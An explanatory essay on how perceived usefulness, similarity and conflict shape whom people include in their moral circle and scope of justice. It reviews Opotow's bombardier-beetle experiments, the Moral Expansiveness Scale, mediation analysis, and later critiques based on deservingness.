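# Who counts as a moral patient: how perceived usefulness shapes the moral circle

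## What does it mean to count morally in someone's eyes?

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can be blamed for anything itself. Most people accept that one can wrong a neighbour or a child, and hardly anyone thinks that one can wrong a gravel path. People disagree about many cases in between, such as pigs, coral reefs, embryos and convicted murderers. Social psychologists have studied for several decades where people draw the line and what moves it. One proposed cause is perceived usefulness, which is how much people think a being benefits humans. The psychologist Susan Opotow called this "utility" when she tested the idea in the early 1990s, using a beetle as the example.

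A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. A healthy adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient. A newborn is only a patient, because people can wrong it but don't blame it for crying. A being either is a moral patient or isn't, but its moral standing, which is how much its interests count for its own sake, comes in degrees. Two people can agree that a hen is a moral patient and still disagree about whether her interest in walking around outweighs keeping eggs a few cents cheaper.

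### The moral circle and the scope of justice

The moral circle is the set of beings to which a person or a society grants moral standing. The idea that this set grows over time goes back at least to the historian W. E. H. Lecky in 1869, and the philosopher Peter Singer gave the image its current form in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Moral circle expansion means granting standing to beings that lacked it before. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, give two legal examples: Spain's steps in 2008 towards basic rights for great apes, and New Zealand's recognition of the Whanganui River as a legal person.

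Critics of the current moral circle often accuse people of speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight solely because of its species. Someone who eats pigs but not dogs because she believes dogs suffer more may be wrong about the facts, but that reason does not make her a speciesist. She would be one if she thought the two animals were alike in every other respect and still favoured the dog.

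Psychologists who study conflict and violence describe a similar boundary, which they call the scope of justice. *Political Violence as Moral Exclusion* (Ofreneo and de Vela, 2006) traces the idea to work by Morton Deutsch (1974, 1985), Ervin Staub (1989) and Opotow (1990). *Predicting Protection* (Opotow, 1994) defines it as the psychological boundary within which considerations of fairness and moral rules govern conduct. Deutsch's example, retold in *Justice seems not to be for all* (Lima-Nunes, Pereira and Correia), was Adolf Eichmann, a good family man who became a mass murderer of Jews. On Deutsch's account, Eichmann had a moral sense but did not apply it to people outside his scope of justice.

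Moral exclusion means placing a being or group outside the moral circle, so that harming it seems acceptable. In *Moral exclusion and injustice*, Opotow (1990) deliberately defined the term broadly, to cover everything from genocide to everyday discrimination.

The moral circle and the scope of justice overlap heavily, and many authors treat them as the same thing, but they can differ. A woman may care about a stray cat for its own sake yet find it odd to ask whether she has divided her time fairly between the cat and her son. She gives the cat some moral standing but does not apply fairness to it.

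The breadth of "exclusion" causes a worse confusion. A juror who votes to imprison a burglar because she thinks he deserves it harms him, but she is applying her idea of justice. A builder who drains a pond without a thought for the newts has no view about what they deserve. Olson, Cheung and colleagues (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Meanings of Moral Exclusion*, distinguish principled harm-doing, like the juror's, from exclusion from moral principles, like the builder's. The juror has made a judgment of deservingness, which is a judgment within justice about what treatment a being merits. Only the builder has put anyone outside the scope of justice in the strict sense. Lima-Nunes and colleagues use "exclusion" for both, as other researchers do. So when people treat a useless animal worse than a useful one, we need further evidence to tell whether they have judged the useless animal undeserving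 or have stopped considering what it deserves.

### Opotow's three marks of inclusion

Opotow's 1990 paper described three attitudes that indicate a person has included a being in their moral circle, which Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) restate in *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*. The person believes that considerations of fairness apply to the being, is willing to share community resources with it, and is willing to make sacrifices for its well-being.

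A person can hold some of these attitudes without holding the others. Suppose that bats have settled in the roof of a church in Vermont. Anna, a member of the congregation, thinks that poisoning the bats would be unfair to them, and she gives up her Saturdays to clean beneath the roost. But she votes against spending any of the church's repair fund on them, because she thinks the money is for people. Her neighbour Tom votes for the spending because bats eat mosquitoes and he wants fewer mosquitoes. He doesn't think anybody owes a bat fair treatment, and he would not give up a Saturday for them. A researcher who asked only about the repair fund would count Tom as the one who includes bats, even though Anna shows more moral concern for them.

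For Tom, the bats have instrumental value, meaning he values them as a means to something else. Anna values them for their own sake. One way to tell these attitudes apart is to imagine the benefit gone. If the town got rid of its mosquitoes by other means, Tom would lose interest in the roost, but Anna would go on cleaning. Many real attitudes, such as a shepherd's toward a good dog, mix the two.

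This makes perceived usefulness hard to study. People often protect useful things, such as bridges, for reasons unrelated to moral standing, so protection alone is weak evidence that they include the protected being in their moral circle. The more interesting hypothesis is that usefulness changes the moral attitude itself. Tom, for example, might come to feel that the town owes the bats something after learning what they do for it. To test this, researchers need to ask about fairness and sacrifice as well as protection.

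### Measuring the circle

In early questionnaires, people were given a list of beings and asked either to circle those that belonged in their moral circle or to cross out those that did not. According to a review by Crimston and colleagues, Simon Laham found in 2009 that people who decide whom to exclude end up with larger circles than people who decide whom to include, even though the two tasks are logically the same. Presumably respondents leave doubtful cases where the task first put them. These lists also record only whether a being is in the circle, so a mother and a chicken are recorded the same way if both are included.

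Crimston and colleagues built the Moral Expansiveness Scale in 2016 to record degrees. Respondents place 30 entities in four zones:

- The inner circle, worth 3 points, is for entities that deserve the highest concern. The respondent has an obligation to ensure their welfare and feels personally responsible for their treatment.
- The outer circle, worth 2 points, is for moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
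- The fringes, worth 1 point, are for minimal concern and no obligation.
- Outside the boundary, worth nothing, lie the entities for which moral concern would be "extreme or nonsensical".

The 30 entities fall into ten categories of three, so scores can range from 0 to 9 for each category and from 0 to 90 for the whole questionnaire. The table shows how Anna might fill it in, beside the category averages from the first study by Crimston and colleagues, which surveyed 117 Americans recruited online.

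| Category | Anna's placements | Anna's score | Sample average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member 3, close friend 3, partner 3 | 9 | 8.90 |
| Ingroup | American citizen 2, neighbour 3, co-worker 2 | 7 | 6.40 |
| Revered people | US president 1, US soldier 2, charity worker 3 | 6 | 5.39 |
| Stigmatized people | gay person 2, mentally disabled person 3, refugee 2 | 7 | 5.35 |
| Outgroup | foreign citizen 2, member of opposing party 1, person of different religious beliefs 2 | 5 | 4.52 |
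| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee 2, dolphin 2, cow 1 | 5 | 3.85 |
| Environment | coral reef 1, old-growth forest 2, Grand Canyon 1 | 4 | 3.53 |
| Low-sentience animals | chicken 1, fish 0, bee 2 | 3 | 2.64 |
| Plants | redwood 1, apple tree 1, rose bush 0 | 2 | 2.52 |
| Villains | murderer 1, terrorist 0, child molester 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Total | | 49 | 44.21 |

Anna's score of 49 is about four tenths of a standard deviation above the average of 44.21. But people with the same total can have very different moral circles. A man who puts all fifteen non-villainous humans and the chimpanzee in his inner circle, leaves the dolphin on the fringes and excludes everything else would also score 49 (sixteen threes and a one). He grants at least some standing to 17 of the 30 entities, while Anna grants it to 26. For most purposes, then, the category scores are more informative than the sum.

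A score also does not show why someone gave it. Anna may have put the bee in her outer circle because bees pollinate her apple tree or because she thinks bees can suffer. The zones are described in terms of obligation and welfare, which should discourage answers based on usefulness but cannot rule them out. Respondents also placed villains, on average, below rose bushes and redwoods, and it is hard to believe they thought murderers were less able to be hurt than plants. Crimston and colleagues interpret the result as villains losing moral standing because of what they did. That seems to be a judgment about what villains deserve, but on this scale it looks the same as indifference.

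There is fairly modest evidence that the scores predict other attitudes and behaviour. In one study, 289 Americans imagined that a dictator would wipe out a group unless they volunteered to die in its place, and said how many of the group would have to be at risk before they would do it. The groups ranged from people in their hometown to ants and coral reefs. People with higher scores were more willing to die (a correlation of 0.25), and adding the scale to seventeen other predictors, including empathy and identification with all humanity, explained about 2 per cent more of the variation. These answers concerned an extraordinary hypothetical, but a later study looked at whether people actually joined a letter-writing campaign for the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal personhood for chimpanzees. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of joining by 1.06, with a confidence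 interval that began at 1.00, so the effect barely reached statistical significance.

The averages should also be treated as approximate. The second study's mean was 54.13, ten points higher than the first's, although both recruited from the same online labour market. The third study's mean was 44.92. The order of the categories is more stable. *Moral expansiveness short form*, by Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, cut the list to ten entities, one per category, partly to remove politically divisive ones such as refugees and national leaders. On the 0–3 scale, a family member averaged 2.98, a dolphin 1.48, a fish 1.28, an apple tree 1.08 and a murderer 0.71. The broad order was the same, with humans first, then animals and nature, and the murderer last.

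### Mind perception

Respondents consistently place chimpanzees and dolphins closer to the center of the moral circle than chickens and fish. The leading explanation is mind perception, which means attributing mental capacities to a being. In a survey published in 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people's judgments about minds vary along two independent dimensions, experience and agency. According to Crimston and colleagues, experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, and agency covers self-control, judgment, communication, thought and memory.

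The two dimensions correspond to the two roles defined at the start. The more experience people attribute to a being, the more they think it has rights, as a moral patient does. They hold it more responsible, as they would a moral agent, when they attribute more agency to it. An infant ranks high on experience and low on agency. A corporation is plausibly the reverse, since people readily say that an oil company planned something and deserves the blame, but few think it can feel pain.

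Mind perception cannot fully explain moral standing, because the same respondents gave forests and the Grand Canyon more standing than murderers. People can also believe that a being can feel without being willing to do anything for it. When Crimston and colleagues gave the dictator scenario to another sample of 96 people (before exclusions), how much experience respondents attributed to entities barely predicted their willingness to die for them, while scores on the Moral Expansiveness Scale did predict it. With so few people, a small effect of experience could easily have gone undetected.

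### Whom people include and whom they ought to include

All of these instruments measure whom people include in their moral circle. Whom they ought to include is a separate question that depends on which features of a being give it a claim on others, and philosophers disagree about that. If someone had given the Moral Expansiveness Scale to slaveholders in Virginia in 1850, many of them would presumably have placed enslaved people at the fringes of the circle or outside it. The scores could have accurately measured what the slaveholders thought, but they would have had no bearing on whether slavery was wrong.

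Findings about where people draw the moral boundary can still give a person reason to doubt her own. Suppose she keeps a fish in her moral circle when asked to cross out the names that don't belong, but leaves it out when asked to write in the names that do. The fish is the same both times, so the difference must come from how she was asked. It is harder to say whether the effect of usefulness is also a mistake, because some people will say on reflection that a helpful creature has earned better treatment, and others will call that a bias in humanity's favour. An experiment can show that usefulness moves the boundary, but it can't settle that disagreement.

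## Does a useful animal get fairer treatment? The beetle experiments

Opotow ran two studies in which high school students judged what people owe a beetle. In the first, *Animals and the Scope of Justice* (1993), she varied what the students read about the insect to see whether their scope of justice changed. They were readier to apply fairness to the beetle when it benefited people. In the second, a year later, she asked whether the scope of justice explains why people protect some parts of nature and neglect others. Students were more protective of a beetle they thought useful, whether or not they thought fairness applied to it.

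### Four versions of a beetle

*An Analysis of Empirical Research on the Scope of Justice* (Hafer and Olson, 2003) describes the three causes of moral exclusion in Opotow's theory. People are more likely to exclude a being if it seems unlike them, if they are in serious conflict with it, or if it harms them. Opotow treated harm as the low end of perceived usefulness, with benefit at the high end. She tested all three causes on one animal, the bombardier beetle, which defends itself by firing a hot, irritating spray from its abdomen.

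The bombardier beetle suited the experiment because most students probably knew nothing about it, so they had little reason to doubt what Opotow told them it did for farmers. Students already have years of affection or disgust for dogs or rats, which would be hard to change with a page of text.

Each of the 363 students read a passage that described the beetle as either similar or dissimilar to people, and as either helpful or harmful. According to Lima-Nunes and colleagues, the passage imitated a textbook article and described the helpful beetle as a natural insecticide and pollinator worth $1 billion a year, and the harmful one as a pest that killed crops and ate stored grain, at a cost of $1 billion a year. This made four versions of the passage, so if Opotow divided the students evenly, about 90 read each one.

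The students then judged two scenarios in which people had a use for the beetle's habitat. People's need for the land was questionable in the low-conflict scenario and more serious in the high-conflict one. Every student judged both scenarios, so Opotow could compare each student's answers at the two levels of conflict. No student read about both a helpful beetle and a pest, so she had to compare different groups of students to test the effect of usefulness.

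Students who read about the helper extended their scope of justice to it more readily than students who read about the pest, and they were more willing to protect it. According to Lima-Nunes and colleagues, students included the beetle only when conflict was low. If that held for the helper as well as the pest, then being worth a billion dollars a year was not enough for the beetle to be included when people badly wanted its land. These later accounts give the direction of each effect but not its size, so we can't tell from them how much the beetle's usefulness increased students' concern for it.

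### Conflict and similarity

Conflict could have lowered the students' answers without changing their views about fairness. A mother with one dose of medicine left gives it to her own child without concluding that fairness doesn't apply to the neighbour's child. Similarly, a student may have thought that the beetle had a fair claim to the land but that people had a stronger one. Opotow's three marks of inclusion poorly distinguish this view from the view that fairness doesn't apply to the beetle. Two of them, willingness to share resources and willingness to make sacrifices, naturally fall when people would have to give up more. Only the belief that fairness applies should stay the same.

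In Opotow's theory, the belief that fairness applies to the beetle changes too. Lima-Nunes and colleagues describe a motive for this: by narrowing their scope of justice, people can go along with unjust decisions and still think of themselves as fair. A developer who wants the beetle's field can drain it with a clear conscience if they believe beetles can't be treated unfairly. Comparing the scenarios is a good test of this idea because the beetle is the same in both. If a student thinks fairness applies to it in the first scenario but not in the second, the reason must be what people want from the land.

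The oddest result concerned similarity. The theory predicts that people will care more about beings like themselves, and there is some support for that among humans. In a study by Joel Brockner (1990), summarized by Lima-Nunes and colleagues, workers who saw others laid off cared less about whether the procedure was fair when the victims were not their peers. But with the beetle, Opotow found that similarity narrowed the scope of justice when conflict was high. Citing her later publication from 1995, Lima-Nunes and colleagues report that similarity had no effect by itself, but that under low conflict, students who saw the beetle as similar were more likely to think fairness could apply to it.

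These findings fit together if similarity helps a being when there is little to fight over and hurts it when there is a lot. Suppose students had rated how far fairness applies to the beetle, from 1 to 7, with these averages (the numbers are invented):

| | Low conflict | High conflict | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle similar to people | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Beetle dissimilar to people | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

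Similarity would make a difference in both scenarios, but in opposite directions, so a researcher who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that it makes none. Perhaps people see an animal that resembles them as a neighbour when there is land to spare and as a rival when there isn't. That is only a guess, and the reversal might not occur with a different insect or a different quarrel.

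The evidence on conflict is also narrow. In their review, Hafer and Olson cite work by several researchers on similarity, but every study they cite on incompatible goals or needs is by Opotow.

### How a cause can work through fairness

The 1993 experiment showed that usefulness affects both the scope of justice and the willingness to protect, but not whether the first change produces the second. The students may have protected the useful beetle because they had come to think fairness applied to it, or simply because it was worth money. Hafer and Olson complain that researchers often used the scope of justice to explain their results without measuring it. Without that measurement, nobody can tell these two explanations apart.

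In 1994 Opotow measured it and tested for mediation. A mediator is a middle step through which a cause produces its effect. If exercise helps people sleep by tiring them, for example, tiredness is the mediator. If tiredness is the only route, exercise will make no difference to sleep among people who are equally tired. If exercise still helps them sleep, it must also work in some other way, and statisticians call this remaining effect the direct effect.

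The calculation uses two regressions, equations that estimate how much one quantity changes with another. Suppose students divide land between a beetle and a town. They also rate, from 0 to 10, how needy the beetle is and how far they include it in their scope of justice. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The first regression predicts inclusion from neediness. Each extra point of neediness goes with 0.5 points more inclusion. Call this *a*.
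2. The second predicts land from inclusion and neediness together. Among students who rate the beetle equally needy, each extra point of inclusion goes with 0.8 hectares more land. Call this *b*.
3. The same regression shows what neediness does among students with equal inclusion scores. Suppose the answer is nothing. This is the direct effect, *c′*.

The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, or 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 hectares for each point of neediness. The total effect is the indirect effect plus the direct effect, which is zero here, so it is also 0.4. A student who rates the beetle two points needier than her friend will give it 0.8 hectares more on average, and all of that difference comes from her stronger belief that the beetle belongs inside the scope of justice.

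Now suppose each extra point of usefulness adds only 0.05 points of inclusion, but 0.6 hectares among students with equal inclusion scores. The indirect effect is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 hectares, and the total is 0.64. Usefulness has a larger total effect than neediness, but only about 6 per cent of it is indirect, through the scope of justice.

### The 1994 results

Opotow predicted that perceived similarity, usefulness and neediness would all affect protection indirectly, by changing who counts as inside the scope of justice. She had 432 students allocate a resource to a beetle and rate the attitudes that define the scope of justice. She split similarity into the beetle's perceived intelligence and complexity.

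Only neediness had the effect she had predicted. Students who saw the beetle as needier included it more and protected it more, and the scope of justice mediated the effect. It also mediated the effect of intelligence, but that effect was the opposite of her prediction. Students who thought the beetle more intelligent tended to exclude it and to protect it less. Complexity predicted inclusion but not protection. Usefulness had a strong, direct influence on protection.

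The table illustrates a pattern like this with numbers that are again invented, using the same 0.8 hectares of land for each point of inclusion.

| Each extra point of perceived … | Change in inclusion | Indirect effect on land | Direct effect on land | Total effect on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neediness | +0.50 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Intelligence | −0.30 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Complexity | +0.10 | +0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
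| Usefulness | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.60 | +0.64 |

As the row for complexity shows, a belief can predict inclusion without detectably predicting protection. One possible reason is that an indirect effect is the product of two steps, so if the first step is small, the product may be too small to detect even when both steps are real. Alternatively, complexity may also have lowered protection by another route, cancelling out the indirect effect.

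The result for intelligence is harder to explain. It seems to conflict with findings from the Moral Expansiveness Scale, on which people place chimpanzees and dolphins well above chickens and fish. Intelligence may make an animal seem able to look after itself, and so less needy. Work on mind perception offers another explanation, because it links rights to the capacity to feel and blame to the capacity to think. On that account, a clever beetle that feels nothing gains little moral standing from its intelligence, and if it also eats grain, it may seem more blameworthy. The statistical method may also explain the apparent conflict. A regression that includes both complexity and intelligence compares beetles that seem equally complex and differ only in how clever they seem, but people don't make that comparison when they rank a dolphin above a fish.

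### Protection without fairness

The result for usefulness matters most because it suggests that people can protect a being for its usefulness without believing they owe it fairness. Tom illustrates this direct effect, since he voted to spend the church's money on its bats because they eat mosquitoes.

The difference matters when interests conflict. Suppose a county protects a wetland because its beetles pollinate the surrounding orchards, and an ecologist then finds that half the beetles would be enough. If the beetles matter only as pollinators, the county can drain half the wetland without losing anything it values. But if the county owes the beetles fair treatment, the harm to the beetles in that half is a reason not to drain it, even if the orchards would still be pollinated. Similarly, a conservation campaign that advertises the dollar value of insects might save a good deal of land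 without changing how the public views insects.

How well the 1994 study supports this reading depends on how well Opotow measured the students' sense of fairness. A direct effect means only that usefulness worked by some route other than the mediator as she measured it. Her questionnaire may have captured their sense of fairness imperfectly. In that case, two students with the same score could still have differed in how far they thought fairness applied, and some of the effect that ran through fairness would appear as direct. The same questionnaire did detect mediation for neediness, so it must have captured some of their sense of fairness. But it may still have missed a kind that matters especially for useful animals, such as the thought that a creature which helps us has earned something in return.

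Mediation analysis also assumes that the causes run in the order the researcher proposes. An experimenter can randomly assign which passage students read, but not what they then believe about fairness. Some students may have allocated the resource on impulse and then adjusted their opinions to match, so that the allocation produced the inclusion score. Others may be warm-hearted and rate every animal as needier, include it more in their scope of justice and give it more. In either case, the scope of justice would look like a mediator when it wasn't one.

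The two studies are also in some tension. In 1993 usefulness widened the scope of justice, and if a wider scope leads to more protection, usefulness should have had an indirect effect in 1994 as well. It may have had a small one beside the large direct one. But the way inclusion was measured could also explain the discrepancy. Two of Opotow's three marks of inclusion, willingness to share resources with a being and willingness to make sacrifices for it, are already very close to protecting it. A student who wants to keep a valuable pollinator alive will agree to share and sacrifice for purely economic reasons, and her score will rise even if she thinks fairness has nothing to do with beetles. Hafer and Olson object more generally that some measures of the scope of justice also capture other things. If their criticism applies here, the 1993 finding is weaker evidence about fairness than it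 first appears. A report of the answers to the fairness questions alone, for both the helper and the pest, would largely settle the matter.

### The missing neutral beetle

In the 1993 experiment, one text described a beetle that earned people $1 billion a year, and the other described a beetle that cost them $1 billion a year. Lima-Nunes and colleagues mention no third version in which the beetle had little effect on people, and Hafer and Olson also describe the variable as benefit versus harm. Without a neutral text, the experiment can't show whether the benefit increased concern for the beetle or the harm reduced it.

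The ratings in this example are invented. Suppose students rated their willingness to protect the beetle from 1 to 7, and the pest averaged 3 and the helper 5. A neutral beetle could have averaged between 3 and 5, or fallen outside that range.

| Explanation | Pest | Neutral beetle | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit wins concern | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Harm loses concern | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Both happen equally | 3 | 4 | 5 |

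The experiment would have produced the same two averages in every row, but the rows have very different implications. In the first row, people are indifferent to insects until they learn that an insect is useful, which is bad for most beetles because most have no recognized economic value. In the second, people feel fairly warmly towards any harmless creature and less so towards pests. In that case, a conservation group would do better to correct false rumours of crop damage than to print leaflets about pollination.

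A billion dollars of damage may well have moved the students further than a billion dollars of benefit, because people usually weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in their research on decision-making. The two texts also carried different associations. A beetle that destroys crops and raids grain stores sounds like an enemy, while pollination calls to mind bees and flowers. A passage about a beetle that cost $1 billion a year to study would have described the same financial loss without making the beetle sound like an enemy.

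The 1994 analysis has the same problem. Even if some students thought the beetle neither helpful nor harmful, an ordinary regression fits one straight line through everyone's answers. It assumes that moving from harmful to neutral has the same effect as moving from neutral to helpful, so it can't test whether that is true.

Students treated a beneficial beetle better than a harmful one, which is a narrower finding than "people give useful animals fairer treatment". It is still an open question whether they would also have treated the beneficial beetle better than a merely useless one, which is the relevant comparison for most insects.

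### How far the findings reach

The studies also covered only one kind of animal, and insects sit near the edge of most people's moral circles. That could make usefulness look more important than it usually is. Someone who doubts that a beetle can feel anything has few other reasons to care about it, so a billion-dollar benefit may be decisive. The same person would presumably want to protect an orangutan even if it did nothing for agriculture. The studies could instead understate the effect, if many students found the idea of treating insects fairly so odd that no amount of pollination would change their minds.

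All the participants were high school students, and the 1993 materials resembled their schoolbooks. Teenagers know that when questions follow a textbook passage, they are usually supposed to use what they have just read. A student who read that the beetle saves farmers a lot of money and then had to decide its fate could reasonably have concluded that the answer was supposed to be based on the money. Farmers with beetles in their grain might respond differently, and so might people who had learned the same facts over several years and half forgotten them.

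The students also gave up nothing of their own. They stated attitudes and allocated a resource on behalf of an insect they would probably never meet. This matters particularly for willingness to sacrifice, because it is easy to approve of a sacrifice one will never have to make.

By 2003, other researchers had done little to test the findings. For the effect of benefit and harm, Hafer and Olson's review cites Opotow's two studies and one by Laura Leets (2001). Later studies by Olson, Cheung and colleagues, in *Deservingness, the scope of justice, and actions toward others*, address a doubt about why a student would do nothing for the pest. She may think that fairness doesn't apply to beetles, or that a beetle that eats a billion dollars' worth of grain deserves this treatment. Larger samples and better-chosen animals would not show which explanation is right.

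## Does the useless being lose fairness, or is it only judged to deserve less?

Psychologists broadly agree that people treat useless beings worse than useful ones, but they disagree about why. In their 2003 review, Hafer and Olson criticized how researchers had measured the scope of justice and argued that rival explanations fitted the results equally well. The main rival is deservingness, the idea that people apply fairness to nearly everyone but treat some beings badly because they think those beings deserve no better.

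### Getting less under a rule of fairness

Suppose two sisters run a bakery. One works four days a week and the other works one, so they split the profits four to one. The second sister is still within the scope of justice, because the sisters used a rule of fairness to set her smaller share. The oven gets nothing because it is outside that scope, and neither sister ever considered whether it was owed a share.

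Many people accept some version of the sisters' rule that those who contribute less deserve less, but few would say that a stranger deserves less because he is unlike them. This makes usefulness harder to study than Opotow's other two causes of exclusion, similarity and conflict. A student who does little for a crop-eating beetle may think it deserves less, like the second sister, or may think fairness doesn't apply to it at all, as with the oven.

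Conway (2008), in *Is There a Boundary to Morality or Justice?*, reports critics' objection that theories like Opotow's equate applying morality to someone with being kind to them. If the critics are right, finding that people refuse to help someone doesn't show whether they think fairness applies to that person.

### A test that separates the explanations

If a being is outside someone's scope of justice, facts about what it deserves should stop affecting how that person treats it. The sisters would change their split if they learned that the second sister had secretly been working nights, but they wouldn't give the oven a share no matter what they learned about how hard it had worked.

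To use this idea, a researcher needs a fact that bears on fairness but has nothing to do with usefulness. Suppose a county has $1,000 to spend on wildlife, and participants say how much should go to rebuilding some marmots' burrows. Half of them read that the marmots' digging keeps the local pasture fertile, and half read that it makes no difference to anyone. Within each half, some read that a storm destroyed the burrows, and others read that a county road crew crushed them by mistake. The marmots need the same repairs either way, but if fairness applies to marmots, the county owes them more when its own crew did the damage.

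The table shows what the two explanations predict, with invented amounts.

| | Storm | Road crew | Average | Effect of the county's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful marmots | $400 | $600 | $500 | +$200 |
| Useless marmots, if people think they deserve less | $200 | $400 | $300 | +$200 |
| Useless marmots, if fairness doesn't apply to them | $300 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

Under both explanations, the useless marmots get $200 less on average, so the averages alone can't distinguish the two. The explanations differ in the last column, because people who think the useless marmots deserve less still respond to the county's fault, while people who have excluded the marmots don't.

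Real results would probably be more ambiguous. If a third of the respondents had excluded the useless marmots and the rest had not, the county's fault would raise average spending by about $133. Average spending could also rise by that much if everyone still applied fairness to the marmots but gave it a third less weight. Respondents who thought useless marmots deserved nothing would also appear to have excluded them, because they would give $0 whether or not the county was at fault.

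With groups of equal size, the comparison in the last column also has twice the margin of error of the comparison between averages, so a researcher would need four times as many respondents to estimate it as precisely. A small study could easily show that people give less to useless animals without showing whether fairness had stopped mattering.

### The critics' experiments

In 2010, Olson and colleagues reported three studies that tested the two explanations against each other. In the first two, they varied the usefulness of a target (the being that participants judge), its similarity to the participant and the degree of conflict between them, as Opotow had done with her beetle. The results gave some support to deservingness and none to the scope of justice.

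This is the most direct challenge to Opotow's reading of her beetle experiments, although "some support" is a modest claim. The failure to find exclusion is also weaker evidence than the positive finding about deservingness, because exclusion is hard to detect in a small sample. Olson and colleagues did not rule out exclusion altogether, and in their third study they tested whether it might occur only under relatively extreme conditions. This was sensible, since the theory was meant to cover genocide as well as everyday slights, and few participants in a psychology experiment face anything like genocide.

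Conway, whose thesis Olson supervised, compared the two explanations in two studies of charitable giving. People generally gave to each charity according to how much they thought it deserved, especially when the situation brought morality to mind. If donors had placed a charity outside the boundary of morality, thinking about morality should not have changed what they gave to it. Conway found no sign of such a boundary for either morality or justice. But charitable giving is an odd place to look for one, because a person deciding whether to donate has already started to consider whether the cause deserves the money. People who exclude a group may never consider that question.

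A separate team, Ross, Lee and Winterich (2014), found that caring about morality can even make people less generous. *I'm Moral But I Won't Help You* reports four studies of donations and moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone. A strong moral identity usually goes with more helping, but people who had one gave less when they held the recipients responsible for their own troubles. They seem to have taken morality seriously, rather than forgotten about it, and concluded that the recipients had no claim on them. They became more generous after recalling something immoral they had done themselves, which made it easier to take the recipients' perspective.

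People also talk about who deserves help when they discuss disasters abroad. Seu (2016), in *'The deserving'*, analysed how members of the public reason about humanitarian appeals and described three recurring ways of talking about deservingness. Such talk shows that people find it respectable to refuse help because the recipients are undeserving, but not that this is their real reason.

### Evidence for both kinds of exclusion

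The critics' later work gave Opotow's view more support. In two experiments published in 2011, Olson and colleagues found evidence both for exclusion from moral principles and for principled harm-doing. They also found preliminary evidence that some causes are more likely to lead to exclusion and others to principled harm-doing. If that is correct, researchers have to ask which explanation is true for usefulness, similarity and conflict separately, rather than in general.

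The answer affects how to persuade people to behave better. Suppose one farmer shoots crows because he believes they kill his lambs, while another burns off a field without considering the mice in it. It may help to tell the second farmer that mice can be wronged. The first already believes he is acting fairly, and a campaigner who calls him heartless will probably start a quarrel. Evidence that the crows feed on lambs that are already dead would impress him more. Olson and colleagues also thought their findings were relevant to the conflicts that can arise when people try to reduce harm.

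In *The relation between people's connection with a target and the perceived importance of justice*, Hafer, Conway and colleagues (2013) proposed that justice matters most to people when they have a moderate connection with a target, and less when the connection is very strong or very weak. For example, a woman whose brother lost his savings might help him whether he was robbed or gambled the money away. If a colleague lost his savings, she might want to know which it was before helping. If she read about the same thing happening to a man in a distant country, she might do nothing in either case.

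In two studies, Hafer and colleagues varied how connected people were with a target, for instance by changing how similar it was to them. They also varied how well the target met the relevant standard of justice, as the example does with gambling and robbery. In both studies, people rated justice as most relevant when connection was moderate. In the second, how well the target met the standard also affected people's decisions more at moderate connection than at either extreme. This is the same comparison as in the last column of the marmot table, with connection in place of usefulness.

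The result supports the idea that fairness can stop influencing people, which the 2010 studies did not. But it doesn't quite fit the picture of a boundary with the favoured inside and the neglected outside. The woman's brother gets the best treatment of the three men, for reasons that have little to do with fairness. A researcher who took generous treatment as a sign of inclusion in the scope of justice would put him at its centre. The result also shows only that the effect of fairness shrank at the extremes, not that it disappeared.

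The curve's implications for usefulness are less clear, because people can depend on a plumber without feeling any connection with him. If usefulness creates a sense of connection, it could bring a remote creature close enough for people to start asking what is fair to it. The curve also means that the result of an experiment with only two levels of similarity depends on which levels it compares. A change from remote to moderately close should make fairness matter more, and a change from moderately close to very close should make it matter less. The curve probably doesn't explain why similarity sometimes narrowed the scope of justice in Opotow's 1993 experiment, because hardly anyone feels very close to a beetle.

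### Layoffs

Research on people offers better tests in one respect, because it is easier to say what a person deserves than what a beetle deserves. Joel Brockner's 1990 study of layoffs comes close to the test above. It found that workers cared less about fair procedure when the people who lost their jobs were not their peers. Brockner examined whether fairness mattered less to the workers, instead of inferring it from how well or badly anyone fared.

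His finding fits Huo's (2002) broader argument that members of a group have an implicit contract to treat one another justly, and that they expect less justice where the bond is weak. Huo's examples include dealings with outsiders and people leaving a group. Laid-off workers who had never been close to their remaining colleagues fit both descriptions fairly well.

Deservingness could still explain some of the result. Lima-Nunes and colleagues cite 1999 work by Larry Heuer and others on respectful treatment, which many researchers regard as part of a fair procedure. People may not think respect is fair when they believe the recipient doesn't deserve it. The remaining workers may have thought that colleagues in another department had done less to earn a careful hearing. Self-interest is another possible explanation. A machinist who sees other machinists dismissed by an arbitrary procedure has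 good reason to worry that she is next, but she has less reason to worry if the same procedure is used in the accounts office.

Brockner compared degrees of closeness, so these findings don't show how perceived contribution affects fairness. To test that, a researcher could tell some workers that the dismissed employees had been highly productive and tell other workers that those employees had produced very little. If low contribution only made employees seem to deserve less, workers would accept the dismissal of unproductive employees more readily but would still object if a manager had invented the productivity figures. If it made employees seem not to be owed fairness at all, workers would care little about how the manager had chosen whom to dismiss.

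### Immigrants

Lima-Nunes, Pereira and Correia (2013), in *Restricting the scope of justice to justify discrimination*, studied how people get from disliking immigrants to supporting discrimination against them. They measured exclusion more directly than many earlier researchers had, by asking participants how far their own group's principles of justice applied to immigrants' concerns. They also asked whether participants supported discriminatory policies, such as making immigrants pay more for social security than citizens.

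In the first study, with 185 participants, a narrow scope of justice mediated the relationship between prejudice and support for discrimination. This held only among people who strongly believed in a just world, where people generally get what they deserve and deserve what they get. In two later experiments, Lima-Nunes and colleagues had participants consider a narrower scope of justice. This increased discrimination only when participants also had the idea of a just world in mind.

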